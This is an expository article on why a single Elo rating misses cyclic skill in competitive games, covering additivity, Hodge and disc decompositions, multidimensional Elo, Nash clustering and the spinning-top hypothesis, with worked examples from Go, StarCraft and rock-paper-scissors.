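# Cyclic skill and the limits of a single rating for comparing AI with humans

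## What a rating claims, and what it means for skill to be cyclic

An Elo rating is a number assigned to a player of a competitive game so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Arpad Elo devised the system for chess, and the governing bodies of world chess and world football now use versions of it. According to Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, it has survived because it is simple, transparent and quick to follow changes in a player's ability. AI researchers also adopted it, and *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) describes it as one of the usual measures when programs compete directly with each other, as in Go or StarCraft.

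The results table for a group of players gives, for every pair, the probability that the first beats the second. A rating replaces each player's row in that table with one number. For some groups, these numbers are enough to rebuild the whole table. They are not enough when A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, because no ranking of the three fits those results. This kind of skill is called cyclic. It matters when placing an AI among human players, because a program can have an excellent average against people and still have a losing record against one of them.

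### The formula and the update

Let d be the first player's rating minus the second player's. The first player then wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

At d = 0, the formula gives one half. At d = 200, the term 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is about 0.76, so a player with a 200-point advantage should win about 76% of the time. In games with draws, a draw counts as half a win, and the formula gives the average score.

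The rating regulations of FIDE (2023), the world chess federation, use a lookup table that gives the same 76% for any gap from 198 to 206 points. At wider gaps the table differs slightly from the formula above (92% at 400 points, where the formula gives 91%), because Elo's original version used the normal curve and the formula uses the logistic curve. FIDE also describes the scale as arbitrary, and adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would indeed change no prediction.

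After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a fixed step. FIDE sets K at 40 for newcomers, 20 for most established players below 2400, and 10 for anyone who has reached 2400. Suppose a player rated 1800 beats a player rated 2000, both with K = 20. The winner had an expected score of 0.24 and scored 1, so the winner gains 20 × 0.76, or about 15 points, and the loser loses the same number. If the favourite had won, the favourite would have gained about 5 points and the other player would have lost about 5.

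As this repeats over enough games, the ratings settle. Balduzzi and colleagues worked out that if every pair meets equally often, the ratings stop drifting when each player's predicted total score equals that player's actual total. The procedure therefore gets every player's average right, but it doesn't guarantee a correct prediction for any single pairing, because errors on two opponents can cancel.

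### Adding up along a chain

The formula assumes that the difference between two players' ratings, each a single number, is enough to predict a result. If p is the chance of winning, the odds are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. Rearranging the formula shows that d/400 is the base-10 logarithm of the odds, so a 200-point gap always means odds of about 3.16 to 1, and a 400-point gap means 10 to 1.

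Now suppose A is rated 200 points above B, and B is rated 200 above C. A is then 400 points above C. The log-odds add, so the odds multiply (3.16 × 3.16 = 10), and the formula gives A a 91% chance against C even if the two have never met. Ratings are useful largely because they allow such predictions, but the assumption that odds combine this way is a strong claim about the world.

A results table is additive if, for any three players A, B and C, the log-odds of A beating C equal the log-odds of A beating B plus those of B beating C. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that a set of Elo ratings can exactly reproduce a table if and only if the table is additive. This is a strong condition, because a table has many more independent entries than the ratings can match freely. Statisticians call the Elo formula the Bradley–Terry model, and a survey, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026),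 points out that a table for n players has n(n−1)/2 independent entries, while the ratings have only n−1. For eight players, that means fitting 28 results with 7 numbers.

Transitivity is a much weaker condition. A table is transitive if, whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A also usually beats C. Here "usually" means more than half the time, by any margin. A cycle is a chain of players in which each usually beats the next and the last usually beats the first. The smallest cycle has three players, and *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (Klimenko, 2015) calls it an intransitive triplet.

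Every additive table is transitive, but some transitive tables are far from additive. The example below belongs to a family of three-player tables in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023). Each entry is the chance that the row player beats the column player. The last column shows the Elo ratings that result when all pairs meet equally often, with C's rating set to zero.

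| | vs A | vs B | vs C | Average | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 155 |
| B | 45% | – | 95% | 70% | 231 |
| C | 45% | 5% | – | 25% | 0 |

This table has no cycle. A beats both of the others and B beats C, so ranking the three by who beats whom gives A, B, C. The table is still far from additive. Odds of 1.22 to 1 for A over B and 19 to 1 for B over C multiply to about 23 to 1, which would give A a 96% chance against C, but A's actual chance is 55%. Elo puts B on top, 77 points above A, and predicts that A wins only 39% of its games against B and 71% against C. These predictions are wrong by 16 percentage points in opposite directions, so they average to exactly 55%, A's actual score.

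So a single rating can mislead even when there are no cycles. *Game Arena* (2026) reports 31,472 games of Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, among eight AI models. The pairwise results contained no cycle, which the paper describes as an optimal condition for Elo. This is a good sign, but the table above has no cycle either, and the rating still puts the wrong player first. Elo needs additivity, which a check for cycles does not test.

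When a table is not additive, the final ratings also depend on the schedule. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, prove that for any such table there are at least two ways of pairing the players that lead to different final ratings. Their proof uses schedules in which some pairs never meet, and schedules of this kind also change the ratings of A, B and C while their skills stay the same. If A plays only B, and B also plays C, then A finishes 35 points above B and about 546 above C. If A plays both B and C, but they never play each other, then both finish 35 points below A.

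### Rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example of a table of results that is purely cyclic. Rock always beats scissors, scissors always beats paper, and paper always beats rock. Suppose a pool (the set of players whose mutual results determine the ratings) has three players, one for each throw, who play each other equally often. Each wins half of its games. As Balduzzi and colleagues observe, all three therefore get the same rating, and Elo predicts 50% for every game, even though every result is certain.

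More games or a better fitting procedure will not help. Suppose each throw won its favorable matchup only 90% of the time. Odds of 9 to 1 correspond to a rating gap of about 382 points, so rock would have to be 382 points above scissors, scissors 382 above paper, and paper 382 above rock, which is impossible for any three numbers.

In this pool, a player who always throws rock has an exactly average rating but loses every game to paper. Someone who knew only the rating would expect an even contest. Describing this player's weakness requires a second kind of measure, from game theory.

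In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. A best response is the strategy that scores highest against one fixed opponent. If the opponent always plays rock, the best response is to always play paper. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines a Nash equilibrium as a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy also secures the highest score that any strategy can guarantee, whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each throw at random with probability one third. Against constant rock, it wins, ties and loses equally often, so its average score is zero. Its average is also zero against constant paper, constant scissors or any mixture of the three throws.

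Exploitability is how much a player loses, compared with equilibrium play, to the strategy that does best against it. The random player's exploitability is 0, and constant rock's is 1 per throw, the most the game allows. A player who throws 20% rock, 20% paper and 60% scissors loses to constant rock 60% of the time and beats it 20% of the time, so the exploitability is 0.4 per throw.

That last player is a real program. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of 1,000-throw matches between 43 programs, nearly all of them from a competition of the early 2000s. Many of the programs try to predict the opponent's next throw from its past ones. Constant rock loses by an average of 610 points a match, and by the full 1,000 in its worst matchup. It looked average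 in the pool of three only because its opponents never adapted. Uniformly random play averages zero. The best program, Greenberg, averages +288, and no program in the pool beat it by more than about 4 points a match.

Greenberg has a better record than the random player, but only the random player is guaranteed not to lose on average to any opponent. *Student of Games* (2021), a paper on a program for several board and card games, describes equilibrium play, which has this guarantee, as "perfect defence". Equilibrium play can win when opponents make mistakes, but in rock-paper-scissors the random player gains nothing from them on average. Greenberg's small worst loss was also measured against 42 particular rivals, and an opponent trained to beat a specific program usually does more damage than the worst existing rival. When Lanctot and colleagues trained learning algorithms against each program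 separately, the average worst loss across the pool rose from 316 points to 420.

Exploitability measures only a player's worst matchup, so it misses how well the player does against other opponents. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both lose every game to their best response, so both are maximally exploitable, even though the first is clearly better at chess. An average would reflect that difference, but it can hide the strong program's one bad matchup.

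### Placing an AI that has beaten most people it met

Suppose a program has played several hundred strong human players and won most of the games. If we assume for now that human skill forms a range in which the program could have a place, what can we conclude about that place?

Here, "superhuman on average" means only that an AI scores above half against strong humans who play their usual game. The results directly support this claim, at least against people like those it played.

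The claim that the program beats each human is about every entry in its row of the table. If the program beats ninety-nine of a hundred opponents with probability 95% and the last with probability 5%, its average is about 94%. If the hundredth person is otherwise an ordinary member of the group, the ratings will make the program a heavy favourite against someone who beats it nineteen times in twenty. One game against each opponent would hardly reveal this, because it measures the average well but any single entry very poorly. Finding such an exception requires repeated games against the same people.

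If the table were additive, a program rated higher than the best human would be the favourite against every human in the pool, and nobody would have to check each matchup. We can infer that the highest-rated program beats everyone only to the extent that additivity holds.

"Cannot be beaten" is a claim about all possible opponents, including ones who play in a way that no human has yet tried. In the terms above, it means that exploitability is zero. Suppose a program always throws rock in a town where everybody throws scissors. It wins every game, so it wins on average and beats each human, but it is as exploitable as a player can be because anyone who switched to paper would beat it every time. The random player averages exactly half against the same town, yet no opponent can beat it in the long run.

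Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that even expert-level AI can be exploited. The best-known case is a Go program that lost to a strategy people could be taught. A program's wins against people who play as usual can't rule out such a defeat, because none of those people used the strategy that causes it.

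## Splitting a table of results into a ranked part and a cyclic part

Few real results tables are exactly additive, so a set of ratings usually gets some pairings wrong. Balduzzi and colleagues use a theorem called the Hodge decomposition to find exactly what the ratings miss. It splits the log-odds of any complete results table into two tables that add up to the original. A set of ratings reproduces the first table perfectly. The second is the cyclic component, in which every player's average is zero, so averaging cannot detect it. If a program has an unusually bad matchup against one human, the evidence is in the cyclic component.

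### The procedure

The calculation has four steps.

1. Replace each win probability p with its log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)). An even matchup becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.85 and 30% becomes −0.85. With natural logarithms, one unit is worth about 174 Elo points.
2. Average each player's row, counting the player's entry against itself as 0. This average is the player's rating.
3. For each pair, subtract the second player's rating from the first player's. The difference is the log-odds that the ratings predict.
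4. Subtract the prediction from the actual log-odds. What remains is the cyclic component.

The sum of the squared log-odds values in the original table equals the sum of squares for the ranked part plus the sum of squares for the cyclic part. We can therefore state the cyclic part as a share of that total.

The same remainder can also be calculated from groups of three players, which shows where it comes from. For players i and j and any third player k, the triangle total is the log-odds of i against j, plus those of j against k and of k against i. In an additive table this total is zero, because the first two terms add up to the log-odds of i against k and the third is the negative of that. The cyclic component for i against j is the sum of the triangle totals over every k, divided by the number of players.

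The cyclic component is therefore zero exactly when the log-odds sum to zero around every triangle. This is the additivity that Elo needs, and it is easy to check because it means the three odds around each triangle multiply to 1. The condition is enough because, when it holds, we can rate each player by their log-odds against one reference player, and the differences between these ratings give every other entry in the table correctly.

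The simple row average works only if every pair has a result. When some pairs have never met, the same idea applies, but the formulas must account for who played whom.

### Three Go programs that form a cycle

Balduzzi and colleagues tried their methods on the Go program Zen and seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo. Three of these eight programs form a cycle. One version of AlphaGo had a value network, which estimates who is winning, and another had a policy network, which proposes moves. The value version beat the policy version in 70% of their games, the policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version in 60% of their games.

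The policy version's 100% win rate has infinite log-odds, so step 1 cannot use it directly. One remedy is to cap the win rate, and a cap of 99% gives the following numbers.

| Pairing | Win rate | Log-odds | Rating difference | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 0.85 | −1.10 | 1.95 |
| Policy version against Zen | 100%, capped at 99% | 4.60 | 2.65 | 1.95 |
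| Zen against value version | 60% | 0.41 | −1.54 | 1.95 |

The ratings are 1.25 for the policy version, 0.15 for the value version and −1.40 for Zen. They predict the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. The remainder is the same in every row because three players form only one triangle, and the procedure divides that triangle's total of 5.85 evenly among its three edges. In Elo terms, each program does about 339 points better against the next one in the cycle than the ratings imply. The squared log-odds sum to 22.0, and the cyclic component contributes 11.4 of that, or about 52%.

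That percentage depends heavily on the cap. At 95% the share rises to about 61%, and at 99.9% it falls to about 46%. As the cap approaches 100%, the one lopsided result outweighs the other two and the share approaches a third. We can't determine the right cap from a modest number of games, since a program with a true win rate of 99% has about a 60% chance of winning 50 games in a row. The share also depends on the scale. One of the methods that Bertrand and colleagues test replaces the log-odds with 2p − 1, which needs no cap, and on that scale the cyclic share for the three Go programs is about 71%. So calling a game "52% cyclic" means little without the scale and the treatment of perfect scores. The cycle exists whichever scale and cap we choose, because it depends only on who usually wins.

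The ratings from step 2 can also differ from ordinary Elo ratings, although the two always agree when the table is additive. Elo matches each player's average score, while step 2 averages log-odds, which gives a 99% result much more influence. For these three programs, step 2 puts the policy version 191 points above the value version and the value version 268 above Zen. Elo fitted to the same three results gives the same order, but with gaps of about 49 and 123.

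### A cyclic component without a cycle

Despite its name, the cyclic component can be nonzero in a table that has no cycle. In the earlier table, A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. There is no cycle, but the log-odds around the triangle total 2.94, so the cyclic component is 0.98 on each edge and makes up about a third of the squared total. Like Elo, the row averages wrongly put B first, this time 136 points above A.

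A large cyclic component therefore shows that the table is far from additive, but this can happen without a cycle. Anyone claiming that a game has cycles has to check who beats whom in the original table. A three-player cycle does guarantee a nonzero cyclic component, because the three log-odds around the triangle are all positive and can't sum to zero.

### Multidimensional Elo

To predict the results of pairings better than Elo does, a model has to store some information about each player's matchups. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that rating several skills separately doesn't help if the model predicts from their weighted sum, because that sum is itself a single rating. Suppose openings count double and endgames count once. A player with 300 for openings and 100 for endgames has a total of 700, and so does a player with 200 and 300. The prediction depends only on the difference between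 totals, so the model makes the same predictions for both players against any opponent.

The model needs a term that depends on the combination of the two players. Multidimensional Elo (mElo) keeps a rating r for each player and adds a vector. In the simplest version, mElo2, the vector has two numbers, a and b, and the predicted log-odds of player i beating player j are

r_i − r_j + (a_i × b_j − b_i × a_j).

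We can think of a as how strongly a player uses some line of attack and b as how vulnerable the player is to it. The term in brackets is then i's attack on j's weakness minus j's attack on i's weakness. These labels are only an aid, since the fitted numbers have no built-in meaning and may be negative.

The added numbers come in pairs because i's advantage over j must equal j's disadvantage against i, so the extra term has to change sign when the players swap places. With one extra number per player, the product a_i × a_j stays the same after a swap. The difference a_i − a_j does change sign, but it acts as a second rating and merges with the first. Two numbers per player are the fewest that give a product term that changes sign. Each further pair adds another term of the same form, and with enough pairs mElo can match any table that has finite log-odds.

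For the three Go programs, one pair of numbers per program is enough. The value version gets the vector (1.5, 0), the policy version (−0.75, 1.3) and Zen (−0.75, −1.3). These vectors have equal length and are 120 degrees apart. For the value version against the policy version, the extra term is 1.5 × 1.3 = 1.95. Adding it to the rating difference of −1.10 gives 0.85, which corresponds to the actual win rate of 70%. The other two pairings work out in the same way.

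That fit is exact by construction. Balduzzi and colleagues ran the comparison on all eight programs. The models predicted the following win rates for the three programs in the cycle.

| Pairing | Actual | Elo | mElo2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicts the wrong winner twice, while mElo2 predicts the right one each time. Over all eight programs, the error was 0.85 for Elo and 0.35 for mElo2, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences between predicted and actual probabilities. Over the table's 56 entries, this corresponds to a typical error of about 11 percentage points per entry for Elo and 5 for mElo2.

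Some of this improvement was bound to happen, because mElo2 describes the eight programs with 24 numbers, although a few are redundant, while Elo uses only 8. The comparison does show that a cycle among strong Go programs can mislead Elo about who will win, and that a small vector can record the pattern. But it used the observed win rates rather than later games, so it doesn't show whether mElo would forecast new games better.

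### The disc decomposition

mElo computes the ratings first and models only what they leave over. In the table where A narrowly beats everyone, this means that the rating part still has B on top, even though the vectors then correct the predictions. Bertrand and colleagues avoid this by not fixing the ratings in advance. Their disc decomposition breaks the whole log-odds table into terms of the form a_i × b_j − b_i × a_j, with no separate rating.

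Each term describes a disc game, in which every player is a point with coordinates (a, b). The log-odds between two players are the product of their distances from the origin and the sine of the angle between them. Each player therefore beats everyone less than half a turn away in one direction and loses to everyone less than half a turn away in the other. If the origin is inside the smallest convex shape that contains all the points, the players surround the origin and form a cycle. If the origin is outside that shape, all the players fit within half a turn, and their angles rank them. Bertrand and colleagues prove that every disc game is one or the other, except in the borderline case where the origin lies exactly on the edge of the shape.

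They also prove that at most one term in the decomposition can be transitive. In a transitive disc game, we can rotate the axes so that every player's b is positive. The decomposition also makes the vectors of different terms orthogonal, so multiplying two of them player by player and adding up the products gives zero. Two lists of positive numbers can't give zero, so there can't be two transitive terms.

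When a term is transitive, its two numbers have a useful reading. The formula becomes

log-odds of i beating j = b_i × b_j × (s_i − s_j), where s = a/b.

Bertrand and colleagues call s the player's strength and b the player's consistency. The stronger player is always the favourite. A more consistent player wins more often against weaker players and loses more often to stronger ones. If everyone's consistency is 1, the formula is the ordinary Elo model.

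This model correctly ranks the players in the table that Elo misranks. One of many equivalent solutions gives A, B and C strengths of 2.01, 1.19 and 0, and consistencies of 0.1, 2.47 and 1. A is the strongest player, but its very low consistency brings its chances in every game closer to even. A's log-odds of beating B are 0.1 × 2.47 × 0.82, or about 0.20, which is a 55% chance. B's log-odds of beating C are 2.47 × 1 × 1.19, or about 2.94, which is a 95% chance.

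Bertrand and colleagues hid 20% of the entries in various tables and used each model to predict them. One constructed table was halfway, in log-odds, between an additive table and a purely cyclic one. The mean squared error on its hidden entries was 0.036 for Elo, 0.034 for a single disc term and 0.0025 for two terms. The typical error therefore fell from about 19 percentage points to 5, but only when the model had enough terms to represent both the additive and the cyclic part. On average across a collection of games played by programs, the disc decomposition also predicted hidden entries better than mElo while using slightly fewer numbers per player.

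Bertrand and colleagues call a game transitive if the largest term in its decomposition is transitive. This is looser than requiring that the table contain no cycle, because smaller terms can still reverse individual results. Their title calls real-world games transitive in this looser sense.

### Getting the order right

The disc decomposition can also misrank the players in a transitive table. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (Vadori and Savani, 2023) gives an example with four players. Player 1 beats players 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities of 94%, 60% and 73%. Player 2 beats players 3 and 4 with a probability of 53% each, and player 3 beats player 4 with a probability of 81%. The correct order is 1, 2, 3, 4, but Elo, the rating part of mElo and the transitive disc term all put player 3 above player 2. The decomposition has at most one transitive term and may have none, even when the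 table is transitive. The paper gives a transitive five-player table that splits into two cyclic terms and no transitive one on the 2p − 1 scale.

All of these methods try to match the size of each result, so they can predict the wrong winner. Vadori and Savani prioritize getting the winner right. They prove that, if there are no ties, a table is transitive exactly when we can give each player a number, called an ordinal potential in game theory, such that the player with the higher number always wins. Their simplest way to find these numbers, hyperbolic Elo, compresses large margins before fitting Elo, so that a 94% win rate counts for little more than a 60% win rate. With enough compression, it always ranks the players correctly if the table is transitive and has no ties.

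In the four-player example, hyperbolic Elo orders all the players correctly but gets the margins wrong. Converting its ratings back into probabilities gives player 1 about a 57% chance against player 2, where the true figure is 94%, and a 100% chance against player 4, where the true figure is 73%. A single number per player can preserve the order of a transitive table or approximate its probabilities, but sometimes not both.

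When there are cycles, the natural extension gives all members of a cycle the same rating. Vadori and Savani fitted a neural network to results between 20 versions of AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. It found nine levels. The top seven hold one player each, the eighth holds twelve players who share a rating because they belong to one large cycle, and the last holds a player who loses to everybody. This is a more accurate way to place an AI than a strict ranking of all twenty, but it is less informative because the shared rating doesn't show who wins inside the cycle. A separate cyclic part of the model has to supply that.

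They also compared how often each method identifies the right winner on samples of nine games. Elo was right in 71% to 93% of pairings, mElo in 91% to 99% and their own method in 95% to 99%. These figures combine the entries used for fitting with the 10% held back, so they mostly measure how well each method summarises a known table.

### Sorting players into counter categories

Lin and Wu (2025) point out in *Online Learning of Counter Categories and Ratings in PvP Games* that a vector of fitted numbers is hard to explain to a player. Their criticism covers vector models in general, including one that Chen and Joachims published in 2016, two years before mElo. Lin and Wu's alternative, Elo-RCC, gives each player an Elo rating and a category, and keeps a table of how much each category gains or loses against every other. In rock-paper-scissors, three categories and equal ratings are enough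 to describe all the matchups.

After every game, Elo-RCC first updates both players' ratings as Elo does. It then draws a category for each player from that player's current probabilities, compares the actual result with Elo's prediction, and uses the difference to make a small adjustment to the table entry for those two categories. It also keeps a running record of how each player has done against each category, and shifts the player's probabilities towards the category whose row in the table best matches that record. To forecast a game, it adds the table entry for the two players' most likely categories to Elo's win probability.

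Lin and Wu tested this on 45 civilizations from the strategy game Age of Empires II and on 91 named decks from the card game Hearthstone. The "players" are these civilizations and decks, which people choose before a match, and the results are averaged over everyone who chose them. The score is the percentage of pairings in which the method correctly identified the stronger side, or identified the two as equal. K is the step size of the rating update.

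| | Elo, K = 0.1 | mElo2, K = 16 | Elo-RCC, 81 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of Empires II, games used for fitting | 68.5% | 51.2% | 94.3% |
| Age of Empires II, games held back | 64.7% | 51.0% | 75.0% |
| Hearthstone, games used for fitting | 81.6% | 61.4% | 95.9% |
| Hearthstone, games held back | 81.3% | 61.1% | 94.4% |

mElo2's poor results are weak evidence against it because Lin and Wu ran it only with K = 16. Ordinary Elo with that step size also scored only 52.4% on the held-back Age of Empires games, compared with 64.7% with the smaller step. Elo-RCC used the smaller step. Its advantage over Elo with the same step is more convincing, at about 10 points in one game and 13 in the other.

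The first two rows also show a risk of overfitting. With 81 categories for 45 civilizations, each civilization could have its own category, and the table could then fit individual pairings. Elo-RCC scored 94.3% on the games it had learned from and 75.0% on the others. With only three categories it scored 71.0% and 66.5%, a much smaller gap, but it also improved less on Elo.

### What the extra numbers cost

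Lin and Wu's 1.26 million Age of Empires matches average nearly 1,300 for each pair of civilizations, and their 10.2 million Hearthstone matches average about 2,500 for each pair of decks. Two human players rarely meet that often. Bertrand and colleagues used a Lichess database of 4.7 million chess games between more than 40,000 strong players, or about one game for every 170 possible pairs. To reduce noise, they kept only pairs who had played each other many times, which left out most of the pool.

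Elo works with little data because every game a player plays helps to estimate that player's single rating. The cyclic component depends on individual pairings, which are much harder to measure. Between equal players, the observed win rate has a standard error of about 16 percentage points after 10 games and still nearly 6 after 80.

Chance alone can produce results that look like cyclic skill. If three equally good players each play an odd number of games against the others, with no draws, there is a one in four chance that the results form a cycle. The Hodge decomposition does not separate such cycles from real ones. Suppose eight equally good players all meet equally often, and their results differ from 50% only by luck. Their table has 28 independent entries, of which ratings can account for 7 dimensions and the cyclic component for the other 21. On average, about three quarters of the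 squared log-odds will then be counted as cyclic, even though no player has good or bad matchups. This share rises with the size of the pool.

Bertrand and colleagues found that models with more numbers per player overfitted more on two sets of randomly generated results. On tournament results from human StarCraft players, even one extra number per player caused significant overfitting, so they added a penalty that pulls every consistency score towards 1, which brings the model closer to Elo. With the penalty, the disc model could predict hidden results better than Elo, but the improvement was smaller than on the tables from programs.

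*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) gives the strongest evidence for staying with the simple model. It confirms that real games depart from Elo's assumptions, then compares how well different methods predict the next game as results come in. On data from Renju (a board game), chess, tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft and Go, Elo and its close variants beat two more complex methods, including a multidimensional model called Elo2k. This doesn't contradict the Go example, because a model that is wrong about a game's structure can still forecast better than one that has to estimate too much from too few results. Measuring how cyclic human games are is a separate problem, which requires data on pairs of players who have met often enough for luck to average out.

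Even with enough data, mElo and the multi-term disc decomposition give only a probability for each pairing, not a ranking, when the cyclic part is large. mElo still assigns each player a number r, but in the Go example, sorting by r would put the policy version first even though it loses 70% of its games to the version in second place. The models also don't determine which opponents should count towards a rating, a problem that Balduzzi and colleagues treat separately with a method called Nash averaging.

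When an AI has played a group of humans, its fitted vector can show that players of a certain kind do better against it than their ratings suggest. The model can then predict the AI's result against another player of that kind before the two have met, provided that the new player's results against other opponents place them in the same part of the vector space. The model has no data for predicting results against a style of play that no one in the pool has used.

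## Estimating how cyclic a game is: the spinning-top picture

A results table covers only one group of players, but how cyclic a game is depends on every strategy its rules allow. A strategy is a complete rule for choosing moves, and even tic-tac-toe has far too many of them to test. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) represents a game as a shape in which height is a strategy's overall strength and width is the amount of cycling among strategies of that strength. The hypothesis is that the games people actually play are narrow at the bottom, wide in the middle and narrow again at the top.

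If this is right, single ratings should work best among the strongest players, and a strong enough program would have few bad matchups. That would make an AI much easier to place, provided we know the skill level at which the narrow part begins.

### Why games might have this shape

The hypothesis starts from what keeps people playing. People who practise expect to start beating players who used to beat them, which is possible only if the game has a strong ranked component. Rock-paper-scissors against strangers offers no such progress. But players also want several styles to be worth trying, and Klimenko had already noted that transitive games are relatively simple and not very interesting. In chess and Go, an opening can do well against some replies and badly against others, so two players of similar strength can get quite different results against the same opponents.

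Czarnecki and colleagues expect style to matter less as players improve, presumably because stronger players have fewer weaknesses for a particular style to exploit. That would make the top narrow. The bottom would also be narrow, because a strategy at the very bottom has to lose even to opponents who are trying to lose, which is hard to do.

This argument gives some reason to expect the spinning-top shape within the range of human play but hardly any above it, a gap that matters for AI. People can like or dislike a game only for what they experience in it. If cycles among club players had made chess frustrating, people might have given it up, but cycles among strategies that no human can play would never have put anyone off.

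### Cycles that any long game contains

Czarnecki and colleagues also proved a theorem about how long cycles can be, which relies on players using their early moves to send messages. They call a game n-bit communicative if each player can send the other n bits of information while a win and a loss are both still possible. Each player can then choose among 2^n messages. By the theorem, for any table of results between 2^n players (rounded down) in which each entry is a guaranteed win, draw or loss, the game contains strategies that produce exactly those results.

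The proof shows how to build the strategies. Take three strategies for Go, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Each signals its number by where it places its first stone, and all three follow the same rule: 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1. When two of them play each other, the one that should lose under the rule resigns, which creates the same cycle as rock-paper-scissors. In a game without resignation, the two strategies cooperate to steer play to the result set by the rule. With more messages, the same method gives longer cycles.

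Tic-tac-toe is 5.58-bit communicative. Since 2^5.58 is about 47.8, every possible 47-by-47 table of wins and losses occurs among its strategies.

For Go, the figure is at least 1,000 bits. The board has 361 points, so if the middle point is left empty, each player can have one half of the rest, or 180 points. Each player can fill that half in any order without any stone being captured, and the 180! possible orders are enough for about 1,094 bits. Both results remain possible throughout because either player can resign. Go therefore has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, a number with 302 digits.

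No human spends 180 moves on a message and then gives up the game because a list assigns them the loss. The theorem therefore shows that enormous cycles exist, but not that they affect games between people who are trying to win.

The proof also doesn't show that games have the shape of a spinning top. It works for any game with enough early moves, whatever the rest of the game is like, and it doesn't establish how strong the strategies in the cycle are. Czarnecki and colleagues place them in the wide middle, because they aim neither to win nor to lose. But the proof doesn't specify how the strategies play against an opponent whose message they don't recognise. Suppose three copies of a very strong Go program each play their own sound but distinctive opening, and the first resigns to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. If the openings are long enough, nobody else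 will play one by accident. The three copies form a cycle, yet they beat everyone else as often as the original program did.

This cycle is near the top of the game when judged by average results, but far from it when judged by exploitability, because anyone who copied the right opening would win every time. The claim that the top is narrow is therefore plausible only if height means closeness to unbeatable play. But an AI's results against humans measure its average performance.

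### Layers and Nash clusters

To look for the shape in data, we need a way to sort strategies by height. The strict way is to divide them into layers, so that every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. All cycles are then inside layers. Czarnecki and colleagues call a game a layered game of skill if the layers also get steadily larger down to some widest layer and steadily smaller below it. In practice, a single upset can force two layers to merge, so they use a looser method called Nash clustering:

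1. Find the Nash equilibrium when only the strategies in the table are allowed. If there are several, take the mixture that spreads its probability most evenly.
2. Put every strategy that the mixture uses into the first cluster.
3. Remove those strategies and repeat with the rest until none are left.

The table below has five players, and every result is certain. Each row shows how that player does against the others.

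| | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | vs E | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | win | win | win | win | 4 |
| B | loss | – | win | loss | loss | 1 |
| C | loss | loss | – | win | win | 2 |
| D | loss | win | loss | – | win | 2 |
| E | loss | win | loss | loss | – | 1 |

A beats everyone, so the equilibrium is to play A every time, and A forms the first cluster alone. Among the other four, B beats C, C beats D and D beats B. The equilibrium plays each of these three a third of the time. E beats only B, so it can't beat this mixture. B, C and D therefore form the second cluster, and E forms the third. The cluster sizes are 1, 3 and 1, so they form a small spinning top.

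E beats B, although B is in a higher cluster. Nash clustering permits this because it guarantees only that the higher cluster as a whole does no worse than the lower one when both use their best mixtures. Strict layers would not permit it. Since E beats B, B beats C and C beats E, E would have to join B, C and D in one layer. Under Elo, B and E get the same rating if all pairs meet equally often, because each has one win.

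Cluster size is also an imperfect measure of cycling, because two players who always draw with each other and have the same results against everyone else will share a cluster without being in any cycle. A second measure avoids this by counting three-player cycles. The table has two such cycles, B–C–D and E–B–C. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) and *JiangJun* (2023), a paper on xiangqi (Chinese chess), discuss both measures and report a spinning-top shape in games between humans.

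A more serious problem for judging an AI is that the clusters depend on which players are in the table. Suppose we add a player F, who beats A and loses to everyone else. The new equilibrium puts a weight of one third on each of A and F, and one ninth on each of B, C and D. The first cluster now has five members, and the second has only E. F wins just one of its five games, but adding it expands the first cluster from one strategy to five, which we could not have predicted from the original table.

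### What the sampled programs showed

Czarnecki and colleagues tested the hypothesis on tables of results between programs. For most games, they sampled about 1,000 programs that choose moves by searching ahead. Programs that searched further were stronger, and different random seeds made programs with the same settings play differently. To fill the bottom of the spinning top, they added programs that search for ways to lose. They then computed the results for every pair and sorted the programs into Nash clusters.

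"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" reports the spinning-top shape in nine tables from real games. The games are tic-tac-toe, a version of tic-tac-toe in which three in a row loses, Connect Four, Hex, Go and the maze game Quoridor on two board sizes each, and StarCraft II. The StarCraft table came from agents trained for AlphaStar, and the others came from search programs.

Most of these games are tiny. The two Go boards were 3 by 3 and 4 by 4, where a search can look much further towards the end of the game than on a full board. In tic-tac-toe a search can reach the end from any position, so every program that searches deeply enough plays perfectly, whatever its random seed. The strongest programs in such a sample have little room to differ. The top may therefore be narrow because of the game or because the sampling method produces less variety at high strength. Programs that vary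 in search depth and random seed also differ less in style than humans and AIs who learned the game in different ways.

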